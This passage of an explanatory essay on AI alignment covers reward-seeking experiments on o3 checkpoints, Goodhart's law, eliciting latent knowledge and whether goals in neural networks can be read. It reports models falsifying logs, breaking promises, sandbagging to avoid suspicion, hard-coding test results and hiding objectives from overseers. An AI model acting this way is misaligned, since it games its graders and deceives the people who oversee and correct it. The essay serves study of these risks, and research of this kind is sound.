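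Another problem is that the o3 checkpoints' reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's. The checkpoints could name the other authority's preference when asked directly, but they rarely mentioned it while working. A model that recalls only that the grader prefers single quotes isn't knowingly overruling OpenAI's leadership, and it might assume that the leadership prefers them too. The design may therefore not have removed all the belief transfer it was meant to remove. This objection applies less to the honesty results, because it is hard to see how a model could think its developers wanted it to break a promise, and in at least one case a model recalled the leadership's ban on broken promises before breaking one.

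### Approval as an end or as a means

A *terminal* reward-seeker wants approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one wants it because it helps with something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights or gaining influence later. The grader gap does not distinguish them, because both do what they believe the grader rewards, so their rates could match in each copy.

The two models could behave very differently once a grader lost its power over them. If a company announced that it would never train its customer service model again, a model that simply liked fives would still want them, while one that had collected them in order to stay in use would have no further reason to. To tell these goals apart, researchers could change what a model believes will follow from a good score, rather than what earns one.

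Researchers could also offer the model a real chance to reveal its goal, as in the honest tests that Redwood proposed. This has proved difficult with o3. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher reports that almost any interaction sets off very long reasoning about the test's real purpose, with layers of guesses about what the testers want the model to think they want. This reasoning can be interpreted in almost any way. The title of a later Apollo Research paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), describes a model from another developer doing the kind of reasoning an instrumental reward-seeker would need.

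### Objections to the method

The researchers use the model produced by SDF to draw conclusions about the original model. This assumes that training on the documents changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that matters. The documents contain no examples of AI behaviour to copy, and the experiments with known traits give the assumption some support, but Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the models broadly before and after. There are signs of side effects. On the early o3 checkpoint, both sets of documents about honesty made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they made honesty more salient.

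A reader of the forum post *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust such documents. One of the researchers replied that it might stop working on more capable models, which would more easily spot false information, and that developers could probably train even current models to notice it. The team searched about 80,000 answers from the models in the study for signs of suspicion and found one, in which the model wondered if the information was a red herring. The search couldn't detect doubts that a model didn't write down.

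Someone in the same reader discussion pointed out that it would be odd for a company's leadership to have a strict policy on quotation marks. If training on code made picky graders seem more plausible, but not picky executives, the gap could grow without any change in the model's goals. The researchers had asked early and late checkpoints to rate how realistic the documents were. The ratings fell slightly for every authority, which counts against this explanation, though the researchers call the evidence weak.

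A more serious difficulty, in my judgement of the evidence as the paper presents it, would be easy to miss in an appendix.

In the prompt version of the experiment, which states the conflict openly, the grader gap did not grow from the early checkpoint to the late one, and in many comparisons it shrank. This version had also passed a test with planted preferences. Højmark and colleagues explain the different result by noting that the late checkpoint metagames more and tends to follow instructions in prompts less closely. That is plausible, but they also count the result against the prompt version because they expected reward-seeking to rise. The evidence for an upward trend therefore comes from one way of instilling beliefs, in one training run.

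### Does safety training remove it?

The o3 that OpenAI released had been through safety training, and the checkpoints in the study had not. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often the model metagamed before and after this further training:

| Task | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks release | 23.5% | 54.5% |

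In the log task, misbehaviour also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the task where a high score blocks release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. These figures are for metagaming rather than reward-seeking, so we can't use them to infer what the grader gap would be in the released model.

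*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related trend during capabilities training, in which the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions. One reader, discussing the paper, tentatively concluded that such training creates a drive towards reward, that safety training removes or at least masks it, and that further reinforcement learning probably brings it back.

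The evidence for newer models is more scattered. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview obtained the correct answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. They also cite early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 that speculated about what a grader would check, and signs of grader awareness in that model's activations even when it wrote nothing about grading. Grader awareness is weaker evidence than a grader gap, but it suggests that o3 was not unusual.

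### Why would training teach a model about its grader?

A toy calculation helps to show when training might favour thinking about the grader. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts at some task. Those attempts earn an average score of G, and the rest earn L, which reflects ordinary skill at the task. The overall average is

V = pG + (1 − p)L

Training raises V by adjusting p and L. If it adjusts the log-odds of each, the push on each one is the slope of V:

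push towards thinking about the grader = p(1 − p)(G − L)

push towards ordinary skill = (1 − p)L(1 − L)

With the invented values p = 0.01, G = 0.7 and L = 0.5, the push towards thinking about the grader is about 0.002, and the push towards ordinary skill is about 0.25, which is 125 times as strong. Ordinary skill will soon catch up with G, and thinking about the grader, which was too rare for training to reinforce in time, will then bring no advantage.

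Suppose a model is trained on many kinds of task. Each needs its own ordinary skill, but the habit of asking what the grader wants carries over to all of them, so the pushes towards that habit add up. With 125 kinds of task, their combined push equals the push towards any one ordinary skill, and with 1,000 it is eight times as strong. The combined push also grows as the habit spreads, so the model could be thinking about its grader on almost every kind of task before its ordinary skills catch up.

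The calculation assumes that thinking about the grader increases reward from the start, which requires a model that already knows what a grader is and can guess what it rewards. It also assumes that ordinary skills don't carry over between tasks, which is too strong, since arithmetic and careful reading help with many of them. With those caveats, it gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking as developers train on more varied tasks. The rise during o3's training fits this prediction but doesn't test it, because the researchers did not vary the range of tasks.

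### When the score becomes the goal

A reward-seeker's internal goal is about the measurement function, but the goal and the function are still separate, because the model pursues the score as it imagines it. The graders in the invented documents did not exist, and o3 used single quotation marks to raise a score that nobody was computing.

This limits what developers can achieve by improving the score. Suppose the telephone company perfected its survey, so that customers gave a five only when their line worked. A model that wanted fives would fix lines as long as it believed customers would fill in the survey. If it came to believe that business customers never receive the survey, it would have no reason to fix their lines.

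## How would reading goals let overseers use abstract targets?

A telephone company can score its model only on things like ratings, transcripts and line tests, because no record directly shows whether customers end up better off. But if its engineers could look inside the model and find out what it was trying to bring about, they could choose a model that aims for customers' welfare over one that aims for high ratings, even if the two had identical scores. Welfare and honesty are *abstract targets*, meaning that designers want them but no available sensor or test measures them directly.

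Paul Colognese (2023), in *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, examined a version of this idea. He mostly ignored practical difficulties, to find out whether reading goals would be enough even in ideal conditions. If we add the reasons for wanting such a method in the first place, the argument has six premises:

1. Developers calculate training signals from observations.
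2. Strong optimisation of a proxy pulls it away from the intended target.
3. An agent holds information about its target before it reaches it.
4. Overseers can read that information and put it in human terms.
5. Overseers can judge an aim from such a description.
6. Overseers can then stop the system, select a different one or rewrite its goal.

The conclusion is that developers could select systems for what they are trying to do, and not only for their scores.

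### What a score can depend on

In CoinRun, the game program stores the coin's position, so the reward can depend on whether the agent got the coin, but no program stores the true state of the telephone company's customers. If two situations produce the same ratings, transcripts and line tests, any score built from those records is the same for both.

Steven Byrnes, in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls rewards "behaviorist" if they depend only on what is visible from outside the system. He thinks almost every reward function in the literature on reinforcement learning and language models is of this type. He also predicts that such rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to be docile while it looks for chances to do great harm, because overseers can only penalize the lies they catch. The argument for reading goals relies on his description of current practice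 but not on his prediction.

### Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is something measurable that stands in for the intended target and usually correlates with it. Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The simplest, *regressional*, needs only a noisy measure.

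Suppose the company has 100 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest survey score. Each model's score is its true value plus an independent error:

score = true value + error

If true value and error each follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.5. True value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a score. The winner's expected true value is therefore only about 1.8.

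| Number of candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value if the company could select for it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

With more candidates, the score overstates the true value by more, but the true value still rises. Noise of this sort makes a proxy disappointing, but it doesn't make harder optimisation harmful. For that we need one of the other forms of Goodhart's law:

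- *Extremal*: the proxy and the target go together in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Higher ratings usually mean better repairs, but the very highest might come from customers who got refunds they weren't owed.
- *Causal*: someone acts on the proxy in a way that does nothing for the target. If the company gives a free month to everyone who fills in the survey, ratings may go up without any more lines working.
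- *Adversarial*: an agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. The model might send out the survey before the customer discovers that the new router doesn't help.

### When does optimising a proxy make things worse?

Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the true value falls. There are two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and the true value of a world is x + y. Neither good can go below 0, and because resources are limited, a world is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximises happiness alone.

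Suppose the world starts with happiness and beauty both at 3, for a total of 6. Spare resources let happiness rise to about 3.6 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to about 6.6. After that, each gain in happiness takes resources away from beauty. The process ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0, for a total of 4.25, well below the original 6.

If the world had started with 2 of each, the same process would have improved it slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth uses this example to criticise an earlier theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which shows that maximising a proxy becomes very harmful if the neglected goods can fall far enough, but they might not be able to fall that far. Neth proposes a different condition, which is that some good the proxy leaves out is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which that good is at its minimum is worse than the present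 one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

That condition seems plausible for the telephone company. If the survey doesn't cover billing, and bills are mostly right today, no rise in ratings is likely to make up for bills that are as wrong as possible. But Neth's result is about where optimisation ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in small simulated environments. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell below a level it had reached earlier.

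Their explanation is geometric. We can represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes the set of all policies a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and training on that reward moves the policy in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, both increase at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. Training is less likely to reduce the true reward when the two rewards point in similar directions, and more likely to reduce it the longer training goes on.

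So Goodhart's law is common but not universal, and the second premise is best read as describing a serious risk for anyone who optimises hard. We also can't infer from random rewards in small environments how often Goodhart's law affects language models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives more direct evidence, reporting that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results into their code or playing down problems in their work.

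### "You get what you measure"

Paul Christiano uses this phrase for what he thinks could happen to a society that relies on such systems. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task, so that we reduce reported crimes instead of crime and raise reported satisfaction instead of improving lives. People would correct the proxies for a while, but eventually this would become too complicated for them.

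An exchange in *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* concerns one step of this story, the claim that organisations with easily measured goals outcompete the rest. The reply is that this holds only where success depends on people's attention to metrics rather than on actual results. A telephone company whose customers all give it top ratings but can't make calls will lose them to a competitor. That seems right for failures as obvious as a dead line, but it is less reassuring about harms that customers never notice, such as small overcharges, which a survey would also miss.

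### Why the information is there before the outcome

An agent needs some criterion for selecting actions that lead to its target, as Colognese and Jose point out in *High-level interpretability* (2023). A thermostat, for example, uses a stored temperature to decide when to turn on the heating. If a simulated mouse can cross an unfamiliar maze to a piece of cheese without turning back, it must be using information about the cheese's location from early on. An overseer who could find that information might know where the mouse was going before it got there.

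An agent seems to need information that favours the right actions if it is to steer reliably towards an outcome. It's less clear that this information forms a goal that we can separate from the rest of the network. We assume here that it does, and discuss the question in the next section.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Colognese divides the alignment problem into two requirements. Systems must never succeed in pursuing an "irreversibly bad" objective, such as deceiving the overseer or removing its ability to shut them down. They must also pursue good objectives and only rarely bad ones. He allows some bad objectives because overseers may need examples of them to train against.

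The first requirement needs three capabilities:

- *Detection*: the overseer can find all of a system's objectives before the system achieves them, both in training and after release.
- *Evaluation*: the overseer can tell whether pursuing those objectives together would lead to good, bad or irreversibly bad outcomes.
- *Control*: the overseer can shut the system down in time.

To meet the second requirement, the overseer must also be able either to write objectives directly into a system and delete others, or to apply selection pressure in favour of systems with good objectives. A later section covers whether anyone can rewrite a goal in this way.

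Suppose the telephone company is selecting from 100 models with the same survey score, of which 50 aim to fix lines and 50 aim to please customers. It can't use the score to choose between them. Suppose also that its engineers have a method of reading goals that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model. If they discard every model that the method labels as aiming to please, they keep 45 that aim to fix lines and 5 that aim to please. The proportion with the right goal rises from 50% to 90% without any improvement to the survey.

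The engineers would have to keep reading the model's goals after release. A model might work out that complaints to the regulator could lead the company to replace it, and start trying to delay those complaints. With all three capabilities, the engineers would find this new aim, recognise it as bad and stop the model before it delayed many complaints. Colognese thinks overseers could relax only if they could also verify that a system's objectives will stay good.

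The plan assumes that a system can't deceive its overseer without an objective to do so. Colognese doubts that his assumptions hold exactly as stated, and this one seems particularly doubtful. A model that learned in training to be agreeable could mislead customers about their bills without aiming to mislead anyone, so there would be no such aim to detect.

A capable system that aims to deceive might also learn to hide its objectives from the engineers' tools. Colognese says the engineers must detect this aim before the system manages to hide it. A method of reading goals therefore has to work throughout training, since checking the finished model may be too late.

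### Can we translate an aim into human terms?

A related problem, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), is how to get an AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Such a plan might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond whether or not there is one. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense know about the tampering.

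More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool them all. It would also be odd to add sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. The obvious way to do this is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions. People can only train it on cases where they are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those:

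- A *direct translator* takes what the AI has worked out about the vault and puts it in human terms.
- A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video.

The two give different answers when the video would fool a person, which is also when people most need the truth. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes. The proof by Friedl and colleagues, described earlier, shows that training can produce the wrong one of two such systems even when every label is right.

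The same difficulty would affect a program that translates a model's activations into a description of its aim. Suppose the telephone company trains one on conversations where its engineers are sure what the model was trying to do. The program might learn to translate the aim, or to predict what an engineer would guess from the transcript. If it learned to predict the engineers' guesses, it would describe a model as helpful whenever the model flattered well enough to fool them, and the company would learn no more than it could from reading the transcripts.

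Translation is sometimes simple. An AI might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The reporter only has to look up the diamond's position and see which description fits. There is no obvious rule of this kind for a customer's welfare.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and his co-authors wrote their report, later ran a prize competition for solutions. *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same thing, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the strategy would reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to what is really happening. This would count against human simulators but wouldn't ensure honesty, because a reporter that got both answers backwards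 would be just as sensitive.

Researchers could also work out how the network makes its choices instead of training a translator. Christiano and colleagues mention this as one way the problem could turn out to be easy in practice. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at about 50%.

Overseers may get some protection even without a translation. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a follow-up approach to distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to. Colognese and Jose suggest a similar approach for goals. If a system has been pursuing a good outcome and the information behind its choices suddenly changes, overseers could shut it down and investigate, even if they can't say what the new aim is. This only works if the original aim was good. The change might also be harmless, as when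 a service model's activations look unusual just because customers have started asking about a new product.

### A good description can fit a bad outcome

Suppose the translation works and the model's aim is "no customer has an open fault". The model could achieve this by repairing lines or by cancelling the contracts of customers whose lines keep failing, and the description would be accurate in both cases. An engineer who approves it because it sounds like what the telephone company wants may be thinking only of repairs.

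Colognese acknowledges that evaluation remains unsolved. The information in an objective may not cover everything that matters about the outcome. Overseers could use a model to predict the rest, but he points out that people who look happy in a predicted video might have been forced to look that way. People also have limited ability to forecast consequences and recognise what is good. He thinks a solution to ELK would help by letting overseers ask about the facts behind the video.

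A more modest option would be to allow only aims that overseers can evaluate, and to shut down any system that adopts another kind. This might work well for a model that aims to get one customer's line working by tonight. It would be much less useful for a customer's long-term welfare, which is the sort of target that made reading goals attractive. Honesty may be an easier case, because an aim like "tell the customer what I believe about the fault" is fairly specific, and an engineer can judge it without forecasting how the customer's life will go.

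### Reading what a model knows

Reading a model's knowledge could also improve the score. If the telephone company had a direct translator, it could ask the model whether a customer's line will be working tomorrow and base the reward on the answer. The reward would then refer to a fact about the line that the survey might miss. Christiano and colleagues focus on questions like this because they are about the outside world, so people can ask them without first settling what an AI is "trying" to do.

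For harder targets, they don't suggest asking the AI whether an outcome is good. They sketch a chain of decisions instead:

1. A person asks plain questions about possible versions of themselves a day from now, such as whether they have eaten or come to harm.
2. The person uses the answers to choose which of those future selves they would most trust to decide for them.
3. The AI predicts whom that future self would choose in turn, and the process repeats many times.
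4. The AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best, as far as it can predict.

This replaces one question about welfare with many ordinary questions about food and safety. Small errors could add up along the chain, but Christiano and colleagues argue that people already take this risk whenever their choices affect who they will become. They acknowledge that these questions wouldn't reveal subtle manipulation, such as a clever conversation that changes what somebody wants.

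Even a reward based on the right facts doesn't determine which goal the model learns. Christiano and colleagues expect progress on ELK to help with this problem too, because both problems involve finding a way to favour an honest system over another that gets the same score. But reading a model's knowledge mainly addresses outer alignment, while reading its goals mainly addresses inner alignment.

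Reading a model's goal and asking the model what would happen if it achieved that goal would be more useful together. For example, if an overseer found the aim "no customer has an open fault", the overseer could ask the model how many customers would still have a contract once it had achieved that aim.

### Which part of the problem is left?

If all six premises held, developers would not need a score that captures everything they want. They could use any training method that sometimes produces a model with the right aim, then find and keep that model. This fits Turner's view that a score is a tool for producing a goal and need not resemble it. Developers could also tell apart models that behave identically in training.

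Overseers would still have to decide what to aim for. If customers disagree about whether low prices matter more than reliable lines, an accurate reading of the model's goal won't settle the disagreement. Accidents would also remain possible, because Colognese's plan is meant to prevent outcomes that a system pursues. It wouldn't stop a model with a good goal from giving a customer dangerous advice about wiring because it had misdiagnosed the fault.

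Readings of a model's goal can also be wrong. In the example of the 100 candidates, the company could average each survey score with an equally noisy reading of how good the model's aim is. If the two errors are independent, the winner's expected true value rises from about 1.8 to 2.0. If the errors are identical, because whatever misleads customers also distorts the engineers' readings, it stays at about 1.8. These figures assume that the company uses the reading only to choose between finished models. If it also used the reading as a training signal, training could change the models in ways that make the reading less accurate.

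## Must a capable system contain a goal that can be read?

Overseers can read a system's goal only if there is something inside the system to read. *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight* argues that there must be, because, as in the previous section's argument, an agent needs some information about its target to choose actions that reach it. The post calls this *internal target information* and predicts that it will be extremely hard to find in a neural network.

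### A thermostat and a planner

The post's simplest example is a thermostat that turns on the heating when a room is too cold and the air conditioning when it is too warm. An ordinary program stores the target as a constant, say 20°C, so anyone who can read the code can read the target.

The constant is less obvious if the thermostat is a small neural network. Suppose one neuron computes 20 − T, where T is the room's temperature, and another computes T − 20. Negative results become 0, and the network turns on the heating if the first neuron has the larger value. Multiplying both expressions by 3 gives 60 − 3T and 3T − 60. The thermostat behaves exactly as before, but the number 20 no longer appears in it, and an engineer would have to know to divide 60 by 3 to recover it.

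A planner needs a way to value the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a customer service model predicts the results of two replies. If it explains that the cable outside is faulty, the customer's line has a 90% chance of working by tonight, but the likely rating is 3. If it sends a router, the chance is 10% and the likely rating is 5. An *evaluation function* then gives each outcome a value, and the model picks the reply with the higher value. The model will explain the fault if the function scores outcomes by whether the line works, but send the router if it scores them by rating.

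Both versions of this planner predict the state of the line and the rating, so a probe could find both predictions in either one. The goal is in the evaluation function. To read it, an overseer would have to find the part of the network that evaluates outcomes, feed it imaginary outcomes and see which ones it scores highest.

### What does the argument prove?

A CoinRun agent could follow a fixed rule of going right and jumping over anything in the way. In the original levels, it would get the coin every time it survived, even though nothing in the agent represented a coin.

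The agent's behaviour depends on where the coin was in training. If the developers had put every coin on the left, training would have produced an agent that goes left. In that sense the rule contains information about the coin, but an overseer who read it would find only an instruction to go right. The argument shows that a successful agent's choices must depend on its target somehow, but not that any separate part of the agent represents the target.

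This agent's target could instead be described as the right-hand end of the level, which the rule does contain. That fairly describes an agent that runs past coins. But if we always choose the target to match the behaviour, the argument becomes almost empty. By that standard, even a marble in a bowl has a target, because it reliably ends up at the bottom and the information that takes it there is in the shape of the bowl.

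*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes two claims about a system. A system is *behaviourally* goal-directed if describing it as pursuing a goal helps us predict what it does, and *mechanistically* goal-directed if we can divide its internals into a goal and a process that pursues that goal. A program might solve mazes by searching through possible paths or by following a good set of habits. The post offers only a conjecture that behavioural goal-directedness leads to the mechanistic kind when the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough.

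Diversity might matter because it greatly increases the number of moves a system would have to memorise. On an open grid of 100 squares, a table that lists a move for every position of a mouse and its cheese needs 100 × 99 = 9,900 entries. If each of 20 squares may or may not have a wall, there are about a million layouts, and the table needs up to 10 billion entries. A program that locates the cheese and searches for a path needs only a few lines. But a network could also learn a short rule such as "turn towards the cheese at each junction", which may be good enough.

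### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

There is a stronger result about a different part of an agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, meaning the probabilities with which actions lead to results. Their agents take a goal as an input. The proof gives an agent many either-or goals and notes which option it goes for, which shows which one is likelier to succeed. If P is the true probability of some result, the error in the recovered probability is at most

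√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If a result has a probability of 0.5, and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.5) on goals with up to 101 sub-goals (n = 101), the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. An agent whose goals all concern the next step needs no such model.

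The theorem doesn't show that a capable agent stores a goal of its own, because the researchers supply the goal each time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less predictable settings and again gives the agent its goal. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

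The paper compares its method, which infers a world model from a policy and its goals, with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a world model. An overseer who has only the policy of a system with a fixed goal can't use either method, because each needs a second input.

An older theorem has a similar limitation. In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the original proof doesn't establish this, and they prove a different version: whenever an agent keeps things within some desired range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, though the beliefs may be trivial. The observer also chooses the desired range, such as 19 to 25°C for a thermostat. Their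 theorem therefore starts from a goal that somebody has attributed to the system, and can't show whether the system contains one.

### What an overseer might have to find

If a network does contain a goal, it could take several forms. For the telephone company's model, they might look like this:

| Form | Example | What the overseer must find |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A limit of ten minutes per call | The number, and what the model compares it with |
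| Evaluation function | A part that values predicted outcomes | That part, and the outcomes it values most |
| Variable fed to a planner | "This customer's line working by tonight" | Where the model holds the variable, how to decode it and what sets it |
| Pointer | "Whatever the latest company memo asks for" | The pointer, and the thing in the world that it picks out |
| Triggered heuristics | "Apologise if the customer is angry" | Each rule, its trigger and what happens when rules conflict |

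The pointer is awkward because part of the goal lies outside the model. If the company issues a new memo, the model will pursue something else even though its weights have not changed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of a mouse that is looking for cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. Someone who read the mouse's mind perfectly would find "yellow" and have to look at the maze to learn that this means cheese.

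A variable is probably easier to read, at least while the model is using it. *High-level interpretability* distinguishes information about the current situation, such as where the cheese is in this maze, from information that stays the same across situations, such as the fact that the target is cheese. It predicts that the first kind will be easier to detect, because researchers can move the cheese and look for activations that change. But it says the properties it lists can't yet distinguish an objective from other information that the agent uses to choose actions, such as the location of a wall.

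*On Goal-Models* suggests that a goal could be a model of how the world should be, much like a model of how the world is. A search for an evaluation function would miss a goal of this kind. An architect may have a detailed idea of the cathedral they want without being able to score every other possible cathedral, and a rocket fixed on a target corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. An overseer who found such a model would still have to establish whether the system steers towards the state it describes or merely predicts it.

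One reader of that post gives the decision transformer as a working example. It learns to predict the moves in recorded games. If we tell it that the player goes on to win and ask for the next move, it plays reasonably well. It has no reward function to find, and we may not even be able to extract its estimate of the chance of winning.

### Clean and messy goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a spectrum of ways a system can pursue goals. At the *clean* end, the system has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, using its knowledge and its ability to reason about means and ends. At the *messy* end, its behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that each become active in particular situations, much as a person might not want a biscuit until they walk past the jar.

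Carlsmith thinks humans fall somewhere between reasoning explicitly about how to achieve a goal and relying on habits, and that AI systems of roughly human ability probably will too. Explicit reasoning helps a system cope with unfamiliar tasks, while good habits help it work quickly on familiar ones. A bond trader with the right instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, even though those instincts would fail in another market. Researchers also dispute whether training tends to produce a general-purpose planner whose goal can be swapped for another.

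Goals can be hard to separate from abilities in a messy system. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages so that he can donate them to animal charities. Fred loves the work itself. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects how he handles the animals even when he tries his best. If a network's values and skills mix in this way, an overseer may not find a part that contains only the goal.

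It also becomes harder to distinguish *final goals*, which a system pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental goals*, which it pursues because they help with something else. Suppose an overseer reads the aim "get this line working by tonight". One model might have this aim because working lines are its final goal, and another because it expects a grateful customer to give it a rating of five. In a clean system, the overseer could check whether the model reasons from ratings to repairs, or whether the aim disappears once the model learns that the customer has already filled in the survey. In a messy system, the aim might have begun as a way to get fives and since become a habit. It would then persist after the survey was filled in, even though nothing in the model values working lines in every situation.

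There is some evidence that goal pursuit in current models is messy. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model told to reach a goal square picked up a useless key on the way in 17% of runs.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to measure inconsistency, by splitting a model's error into two parts:

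error = bias² + variance

If a service model pays every refund £3 too high, its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its mean squared error is 9. If it pays half of them £3 too high and the other half £3 too low, its bias is 0 and its variance is 9, so the mean squared error is the same. The first model could be pursuing the wrong goal or just using a bad formula, while the second model's errors give no evidence of a goal. In one synthetic environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. This is a reason to doubt that every failure of a capable model comes from a hidden goal, but it is little evidence of what the model is aiming for when it succeeds.

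Carlsmith notes that messy goals could still be dangerous, since humans have them. But he tentatively suggests that a schemer may need cleaner goals than a model that is simply helpful. A schemer behaves well only because it calculates that this serves some other aim, and it has to be ready to stop when it no longer does. If he is right, the systems that overseers most need to read may be the most likely to have a distinct goal, though they would have a reason to hide it.

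### Can a classifier find goals in a network's weights?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that networks contain goals in a detectable form. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups and were easy enough for the networks to learn. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither kind did better than chance.

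They conclude that networks don't directly encode goals, because different internal arrangements can do the same job (*multiple realisability*). A network with only two weights shows that this is a real obstacle. Suppose the first weight multiplies the input and the second multiplies the result. The weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) both multiply it by −6. No weighted sum of the two weights can separate the networks that multiply by 6 from those that multiply by −6, but multiplying the weights together does.

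Larger networks add another difficulty, because the order of the neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Ten neurons can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network does. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues explain in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) that standard classifiers ignore this. According to *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026), classifiers designed to account for it are the state of the art for reading the weights of simple networks.

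Such methods can work well. Kahana and colleagues compared several on networks that had each learned to reproduce one image of a handwritten digit. Each method had to identify the digit. Using only the weights, a method based on simple statistics was right 39.8% of the time, and one that treats the network as a graph of connected neurons was right 92.3% of the time. Their own method, which runs the network on 128 chosen inputs and classifies its outputs, was right 98.4% of the time, though this is closer to testing behaviour than to reading the network's internals.

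The failure in the 1,000-network experiment shows that an overseer can't expect to train an ordinary classifier on the raw weights of many networks and then use it to read the goal of a new one. It doesn't show that the weights lacked the information. A network's weights determine everything it does, so if two networks sort points differently, their weights must differ in some relevant way.

It is also weak evidence about activations, because the classifiers did not receive them as input. Its networks sort points without planning or predicting the results of any action, so they have a task but arguably no internal goal, just as the bottle cap has a purpose but no goal.

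Rajcic and Søgaard also object on conceptual grounds that there is no objective fact about which goal a system has. A mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger. For many practical purposes, we can find out which by giving the mouse a choice between them. If two descriptions of a goal predict the same behaviour in every possible situation, an overseer can safely use either. The problem is harder when a system has never had to choose between the possible goals, so its behaviour in a new situation depends on details that nobody would call a goal.

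They also cite research that found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task, and take this to show that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. But a signal that rises as a mouse gets closer to its goal is a kind of success metric. An overseer could use it to learn that the mouse is pursuing something and how far along it is, even if the signal doesn't reveal what the goal is.

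### When does an internal state represent a goal?

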